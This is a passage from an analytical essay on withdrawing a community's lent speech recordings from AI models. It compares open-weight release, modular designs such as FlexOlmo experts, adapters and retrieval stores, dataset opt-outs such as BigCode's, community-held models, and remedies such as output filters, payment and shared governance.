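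The four synthesisers are technically about as easy to remove as a model can be. The team trained a separate one for each language, so Meta could delete these four without changing the others or retraining anything. The obstacle is that people have been able to download them since 2023.

### Copies that nobody can recall

A downloaded model is a file that runs without contacting the company that made it. When the developer publishes a new version, the old file stays on the disks of people who downloaded it. People also compress, rename and fine-tune open-weight models, then upload the results elsewhere. Taking down the original page and asking other sites to remove their copies is worth doing because it would reduce new downloads, but it would not affect the copies people already have.

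The licence doesn't help either, since Meta cannot revoke it for people who already have the models and follow its terms. Creative Commons says its licences impose no restrictions where no copyright exists, so if courts decided that copyright does not protect model weights, even the ban on commercial use might not be binding.

Meta could license only the rights it held, so a narrator or a Bible publisher might still have a claim against people who use the models. The claimant would have to find those users one by one, and in some countries would first have to persuade a court that the weights contain a copy of the recording.

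Open release comes closer than any other obstacle to making removal impossible for the developer, because the developer has given up control of the model, not because removal is mathematically impossible. More money or better records would not solve this. With a complete register of downloads, the developer would know whom to ask but could not make them comply. Open release also benefits the community, which can download the model and test it without the developer's help.

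### Influence on other languages

A model that serves many languages also carries the recordings' influence into languages other than the community's own. Developers increase this influence on purpose when they give small languages more weight in training. For MMS, Pratap and colleagues sampled each language $l$ within a dataset in proportion to the square root of its share of the data:

$$p_l \propto \left(\frac{n_l}{N}\right)^{0.5}$$

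where $n_l$ is the number of hours in that language and $N$ the total. A language with 32 hours has a hundredth of the data of one with 3,200 hours, but the model meets it a tenth as often. Each of its hours therefore counts ten times as much.

Adding languages to a shared speech recogniser can make it less accurate on the languages it already covered. When Pratap and colleagues extended a recogniser from 61 languages to 1,107 and shared all the weights between them, its error rate on the first 61 rose by 5.1 percentage points. The increase was 0.4 points when each language also had its own adapter, a small set of extra weights.

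*Developing multilingual speech synthesis system for Ojibwe, Mi’kmaq, and Maliseet* (2025) finds that one model trained on these three North American languages can do better than a separate model for each, especially when there is little data. Keren and colleagues describe a speech recogniser that can transcribe a language it never trained on if a user provides a few transcribed clips, though less accurately than languages it trained on. They attribute this ability partly to the diversity of its training data.

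If the developer trained such a model on the lent recordings, deleting the adapter for the community's language would not remove the recordings' effect on the shared weights. A test in that language might miss this effect, because part of it shows up only when the model transcribes the neighbours' speech. Retraining without the recordings would remove it, so the obstacle is again cost, but the neighbours' speech recogniser may also get worse, although they withdrew nothing. The developer could make up that loss only with new data from people who agree to provide it.

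Even after exact removal, anyone with a few clips and transcripts, perhaps from the archive's own website, could get a recogniser of this kind to transcribe the community's language again. The recogniser would use what it had learned from other languages.

### When "impossible" means "expensive"

A sceptical community could answer most of this by saying that a developer can always delete a model it holds. Deletion takes minutes, needs no forget set, and works regardless of how many stages the training had. The FTC has made companies delete models. A developer that calls removal impossible usually means that it cannot remove the recordings and still keep the model at a price it is willing to pay.

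The reply is right about any model the developer still controls, but deletion may not be reasonable. Bogen and colleagues think requiring a developer to erase a whole model because one person asked would probably be an extreme reading of the GDPR, since the model also depends on data from thousands of other people. That seems fair for a general model, but it is a weak reason to keep a synthesiser that speaks with one reader's voice.

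### The last chance for a complete withdrawal

For the lent recordings, the obstacles build up as the data moves from the archive to the public.

| Stage | New obstacle | What complete withdrawal would take |
|---|---|---|
| Only the archive has the recordings | None | The archive returns the tapes and deletes its copies |
| The archive puts transcripts online | Unknown copies | Every crawler and reposter deletes them, which nobody can confirm |
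| The developer prepares its data | Clips and tokens without a link to their source | The developer finds and deletes every form of the files |
| Training is under way | Influence on shared weights, over several stages | Training resumes from a checkpoint saved before the first transcript |
| The finished model is still private | Derived models and synthetic text | The developer retrains or deletes the model and everything made from it |
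| Customers use the model on the developer's servers | Outputs that users have saved or published | The same, but those outputs remain |
| The developer publishes the weights | Copies outside its control | Every holder of a copy would have to cooperate |

If the archive never put the transcripts online, withdrawal could have been complete until the developer first let outsiders use the model. After that, some of the model's outputs could not be recalled. If the model stayed on the developer's servers, the developer can still remove the recordings' influence from every set of weights, at a cost, even three years later. If the developer published the weights, it could do this only before publication. For the New Testament readers, the weights were published on 22 May 2023, and the paper in which language workers object on their behalf dates from June 2026.

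If the archive did put the transcripts online, complete withdrawal became doubtful as soon as a crawler copied them. The developer could still have fully carried out its own part of the withdrawal until it released the model. But the release may have come only a few weeks after training ended, and the community had no reason to object in time unless somebody told it that training had taken place.

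## Building models from which data can be withdrawn, and remedies where it cannot

A developer can make later withdrawal much easier by designing the model, before training, to keep what it learns from each contributor separate. A developer that has already trained an ordinary model can still offer the community some remedy, but usually less than removal.

### Parts that a developer can detach

Some large language models have a mixture-of-experts design. Each layer contains several smaller networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them to process each token. Developers normally train all the experts together on all the data. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, train them separately, one for each data owner:

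1. The developer trains an ordinary model on public data. Theirs had 7 billion weights and trained on a trillion tokens.
2. Each owner takes a copy and adds a second expert to every layer, which starts out identical to the public one.
3. The owner freezes the public model and trains only the new expert and its entry in the router. Because the public expert stays active, the new one learns to work alongside it.
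4. The owners send their experts to the developer, who places them side by side in one model. The data never leaves the owners' machines.

For a token with representation $x$, a layer's output is

$$y = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top }k} w_i\,M_i(x)$$

where $M_i$ is expert $i$. The share $w_i$ depends on how well $x$ matches $r_i$, a list of numbers that initially summarises a sample of that owner's documents. Suppose the router gives the lending community's expert a share of 0.7 and the public expert 0.3. To withdraw the recordings, the developer deletes $M_i$ and $r_i$, and the public expert's share becomes 1. Nobody has to retrain anything. Unlike SISA, which puts every question to all its models, this design can send text in a small language to the expert that knows it.

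Shi and colleagues tested the design with up to seven datasets standing in for private ones, including news, code and Reddit posts. The table gives average scores.

| Model | Four datasets | Eight datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Public data only | 36.9 | 42.4 |
| Best earlier way of combining separately trained models | 43.4 | 47.6 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 | 52.4 |
| Joint training, same computation, half the data | 46.3 | not tested |
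| Joint training, same data, twice the computation | 51.5 | not tested |

The abstract reports a 41% improvement over the public model, but a rise from 42.4 to 52.4 is 24%. The last two rows compare FlexOlmo's separate training with joint training. FlexOlmo did slightly better than joint training on the same computing budget, and 3.7 points worse than joint training on the same data.

When Shi and colleagues detached the news expert, the model got worse at writing news but hardly changed on other tasks. The loss depends on what the public data already covers. The public model scored 76.0 on news writing and the full model 80.7, whereas in mathematics the scores were 8.2 and 48.5. For a language with few public texts, the loss would probably be large, as in mathematics, so detaching the community's expert could remove most of the model's ability in that language.

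### What stays behind

Shi and colleagues promise that removing an expert completely removes its data. This holds for the frozen layers, which were never updated on the owner's data. Freezing them also makes removal unusually easy to check, because an auditor can compare the remaining files with the public model that the developer released beforehand. The auditor would still need to confirm that customers are using the reduced model.

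The promise does not cover any copies of the transcripts in the public data, because the public model learned from those too.

An optional last step slightly weakens the promise. To improve the router, each owner can pick public documents that resemble its private ones, and the developer adjusts all the router entries on the combined selection. The entries that remain after a withdrawal therefore still reflect, very indirectly, what the withdrawn data looked like. The developer can avoid this by skipping the step, which lowers the average score from 52.4 to 51.3, or by repeating it without the withdrawn owner's selection, which would take at most about 400 GPU-hours at 5 billion tokens.

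More influence remains if the owners also teach their experts to follow instructions or use tools. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, found that freezing the shared layers no longer works for this training. An expert for using software tools scored 20.3 with frozen layers and 46.4 when training could also change the layers that read and produce tokens. They therefore let each expert change some shared layers and average the resulting versions when they merge the experts. Deleting an expert later does not remove its contribution to that average.

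The method was designed for upgrading experts, but it also offers a way to withdraw one. The developer can recompute the average of the shared layers without the withdrawn expert's version and retrain the router, which needed only 5% of the fine-tuning data. This is possible only if the developer has kept every expert's version of those layers, rather than just the average. The result should be free of the withdrawn expert's influence, since no expert learned from another.

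*EMO* (2026) takes an approach less suited to withdrawal. It points out that sorting pretraining data into domains is difficult and lets the experts specialise by themselves, requiring only that all tokens in a document use the same small pool of experts. This avoids the need for domain labels, but one expert may then be trained on data from hundreds of owners. Withdrawal requires labels that identify the owner of each document, and no training method can supply those.

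### Adapters and retrieval stores

A FlexOlmo expert is far too big for the lent recordings. Each has roughly 4 billion weights, and even the smallest private dataset in the tests had about 2,000 times as many tokens as the transcripts. An adapter is a better fit. It leaves a weight matrix $W$ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. An adapter of rank 16, meaning that $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, has only 131,000. Deleting the adapter's file restores the original model exactly, unless the developer has added $BA$ to $W$ and kept no copy of the original $W$.

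Partial withdrawals are also cheap. If the storyteller wants her six hours removed and the others want theirs kept, the developer can retrain the adapter on the remaining 294 hours. Ten passes over the transcripts with a 70-billion-weight model take about 15 GPU-hours, or $30.

*FlexMoRE* (2026) replaces most of FlexOlmo's experts with adapters. According to *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026), a post by Ai2, the institute behind FlexOlmo, the best version outperformed full-size experts while using less than a third of the weights. Low-rank adapters were enough for recalling facts, but reasoning needed higher ranks, and learning a new language might too.

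The design allows one adapter to be built on another. If a neighbouring community builds its adapter on the lending community's, deleting the lending community's adapter breaks the neighbour's, which has also learned from it. Each community's adapter should therefore be built directly on the public model.

With a retrieval store, the model need not train on the recordings at all. The developer of *SILO Language Models* (2023) trains the weights only on text with permissive licences and puts riskier text in a store that the model consults while running. In the kind of retrieval it uses, the probability of the next token is a mixture:

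$$p = \lambda\,p_{\text{store}} + (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{model}}$$

Here $p_{\text{store}}$ comes from stored passages whose wording resembles the text so far, and $\lambda$ sets their weight. Suppose the model alone gives the name of a storyteller's grandfather a probability of 0.1%, the store gives it 80%, and $\lambda$ is 0.3. The mixture gives it about 24%. Once the developer deletes the transcripts from the store, along with any indexes and caches, the probability goes back to 0.1%.

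Without its store, the SILO model did poorly on kinds of text missing from its licensed data. With the store, it came much closer to a model trained without restrictions, and sometimes did better. But those results measure text prediction, and a model learns grammar poorly from looking up passages. A model that has never trained on the community's language might find the right story and still be unable to discuss it. A store also holds the actual words, so while consent lasts, it exposes a restricted story more than weights do.

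Critics can fairly object that separable designs reduce performance and seem to be rare among the largest models. FlexOlmo's biggest version has 37 billion weights, and the computation needed to run it grows with the number of active experts. In one comparison, it scored 52.8 against 49.8 for an ordinary model trained with the same computation, but needed 2.5 times the computation to answer. However, a developer could train one large model on data whose status is settled and attach separate parts only for contributors who may withdraw. For 5 million tokens out of 15 trillion, the extra computation can hardly be the obstacle, and sorting the data by owner beforehand is harder.

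### Opt-outs from datasets

Most model developers have offered something simpler, a way to opt out of the dataset. BigCode, a research collaboration led by the companies Hugging Face and ServiceNow, published The Stack, a large collection of public computer code, in October 2022. A few weeks later, it added a tool called "Am I in The Stack". Hughes, de Vries and colleagues (2023) describe how it works in *The BigCode Project Governance Card*. Programmers enter their username on GitHub, the site the code came from, to see which of their projects are in the dataset. They can then request removal in two clicks, and BigCode checks that the request comes from the owner's account. It keeps a list of validated requests so that the code does not return in later versions.

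Few people have used BigCode's opt-out. *SantaCoder* (2023) reports nine early requests covering 299 projects, 138 of which were in the dataset. By the time BigCode prepared the data for its StarCoder model, 44 people had opted out of a collection drawn from 137 million projects. This may be partly because people were content to stay, since nobody BigCode interviewed wanted to leave. But the interviews and workshops involved only 50 people, mostly from North America and Europe, in jobs such as research and software engineering. Some people who opted out said BigCode should have asked first, and others said it was unfair to use their code without payment.

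A withdrawal request takes effect only in the next version of the dataset. BigCode's *Datasets* page announced updates every three months, but its *Dataset Card for The Stack* shows that, in the original series, version 1.2 honours requests made by 9 February 2023 and version 1.3 honours those made before 29 July 2026. Anyone who downloads the dataset must agree to switch to the newest permitted version. People had downloaded it about 50,000 times by May 2023, and BigCode can notify them but can hardly check what they do.

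An opt-out does not change models that have already been trained. Hughes and colleagues call removing specific information from trained weights an open technical challenge. In *Legal issue(s)*, a complaint on Hugging Face's site, the developer arborelia reported that version 2.1 of the dataset no longer contained their withdrawn code. According to the complaint, however, Hugging Face was still distributing version 2.0.1, which BigCode had used to train StarCoder2.

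The Apertus team (Hernández-Cano and colleagues) honoured later opt-outs more thoroughly for web pages, applying site owners' 2025 instructions to pages crawled years before. But they checked only the domains that supplied the most text, and treated text as usable where they found no robots.txt file. A small language archive could easily fall outside those domains or have no such file. Much of the code in Apertus's training data also came from version 1.2 of The Stack, so code from a programmer who opted out in March 2023 could still have been used to train a model released in September 2025.

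Opt-outs place the burden on the people who object. They have to learn that the dataset exists, find their material in it and prove that it is theirs, and they may have to repeat this for each new dataset. Copies add to the work. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that anyone may copy openly licensed code into another project, where the original author's request does not cover it. In the forum post *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, a contributor objected to the use of work done for the NixOS software project but could not opt out, because only the organisation could. An elder whose voice is in an archive's collection would also be unable to opt out, because only the archive could.

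For anonymous web pages, developers can reasonably answer that asking millions of people first is impractical and that an opt-out is better than nothing. That answer is weak for 300 hours of speech from a named archive, which the developer could have contacted with a single letter. A fairer opt-out would let a community authority register once for all its material and would oblige developers to check the register before every training run. The Stack, by contrast, now requires more people to opt out if they want their code excluded. Its first version left out code without a recognised open licence, but Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, from July 2026, includes files with no licence at all. According to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, later patch releases remove the code of people who opt out.

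### Keeping the model at home

A community that holds both the recordings and the model can withdraw data without anyone else's permission. Te Hiku Media, the broadcaster behind the Kaitiakitanga licence, has worked this way for years. Five iwi (tribes) in the far north of New Zealand own it collectively. *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022), its own account, describes how it built a platform for its recordings in 2014, partly to give the 84% of iwi members who live elsewhere access without relying on a foreign company. The broadcaster later digitised thousands of hours of archived audio.

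Transcribing its many recordings by hand was slow, so from 2018 Te Hiku Media developed its own speech recogniser, along with what it calls the first synthesised Māori voice. It regards itself as the guardian of the recordings, not their owner, and expects people who handle them to know who the speakers were and how they are related. This gives it a better record of provenance than most companies have. If a family withdraws a grandmother's interviews, the staff will know which ones they are and whom to ask about the rest.

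Developers who keep models on their own hardware can struggle to build good ones. *Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development* describes attempts at the University of Waikato to build language models on ordinary graphics cards kept on campus. The researchers could not train a model from scratch, so they fine-tuned existing ones, but good Māori text was scarce. One large web collection contained poor text that was often not Māori at all, and a native speaker judged machine translations into Māori poor. GPT-2 XL, fine-tuned on a small set of translated sentences, mostly repeated a few phrases, and a fine-tuned Llama 2 answered one question by repeating a single word. Narrow tasks went better, and a small translation model learned almost perfectly to replace doubled vowels with the long-vowel marks of modern Māori spelling.

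Those models date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do much better. But communities would still need to start from someone else's model. Before any fine-tuning, Llama 2 had learned some Māori and some Māori mythology from text that Meta chose. A community can delete its own fine-tuned version, but not what the original model learned about it from other text.

Adapters could make possession more practical. The Danish project behind *FlexMoRE* aims to let people download only the parts they need and run them on their own hardware. The lending community could similarly run a public model on its own hardware, with an adapter trained on its recordings. If the community never shares the adapter, it can withdraw the adapter at any time by switching off its machine. It would have to maintain that machine and pay someone who understands it.

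### Remedies for a model that already exists

A developer that trained an ordinary model on the recordings and will not retrain it can still offer several remedies. The table compares them with the community's five demands.

| Remedy | Stop further use | Return or delete copies | Remove the influence | Control derived models | Receive evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | No | No; the filter may need a copy | No | Can block a story or a voice | Trial prompts |
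| Ending future use | For new training only | Yes, if the developer also deletes its files | No | No | Lists of training data |
| Retiring the model | Yes, for that model | No | Yes, for every copy the developer deletes | Only those the developer holds | Visible in the product, less so in storage |
| Payment | No | No | No | No | Sales figures, at most |
| Shared governance | If the community has a veto | If the agreement includes it | No | Yes, for models the developer controls | Yes, with access to records |

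An output filter takes effect quickly. Developers can compare outputs with a large collection, as BigCode does with search tools that let programmers check whether generated code matches anything in The Stack. A filter could use the same comparison to block any answer that repeats a long stretch of a transcript. It would miss a translation, and nobody can force people who have downloaded the weights to use it. A filter is therefore most useful for protecting a restricted story on a hosted model until the developer can retire that model.

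Ending future use of the data costs the developer almost nothing, so it has little excuse to refuse. But the existing model could still run for years, so the community should also ask for a date when it will be retired. If it is a general model that would be replaced within a year or two anyway, the developer is only committing to a date. A developer has no good reason to delay retiring a speech synthesiser that imitates one person.

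Payment could be based on the transcripts' share of the training tokens or on the cost of replacing them. The training run cost $9 million, and the transcripts' share of that is about $3. Recording and transcribing 300 new hours would cost $165,000, if speakers and transcribers earned $50 an hour and each recorded hour took ten hours to transcribe. Replacement cost is the better guide, because the recordings matter mainly for a language in which the developer has little other data. With a detachable expert, the two sides could also measure how much worse the model performs without it.

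The more serious objection is that payment may let a developer buy its way past a refusal, by using any recording and settling later for a known sum. Many communities would find that insulting, especially for ceremonies or the voices of the dead. Payment can still be right for past use that cannot be undone. The Havasupai received money, but they also got their blood samples back. A settlement for the recordings should also include more than money, by stating that the payment covers past use and gives no permission for future use.

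Shared governance helps most when a community objects more to how a model is used than to its existence. The community could veto new releases, approve or refuse synthetic voices, and see records of what the developer trained. A seat on an advisory board with no veto would meet none of the five demands. Even a veto gives the community little control over a model that the developer has already published.

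Withdrawal may also deprive other people of a speech recogniser they rely on, including neighbours who speak the same language and the community's own children. That is a good reason to give notice and to let the neighbours supply their own recordings. If each community has its own adapter, one community can withdraw its data without switching off another's adapter. But the usefulness of a tool cannot replace consent, since a developer could make the same argument for any data it took. The community may also want to keep the speech recogniser and end only the developer's control of it. The developer could then hand it over with its training records and delete its own copies, and the children could go on using it.
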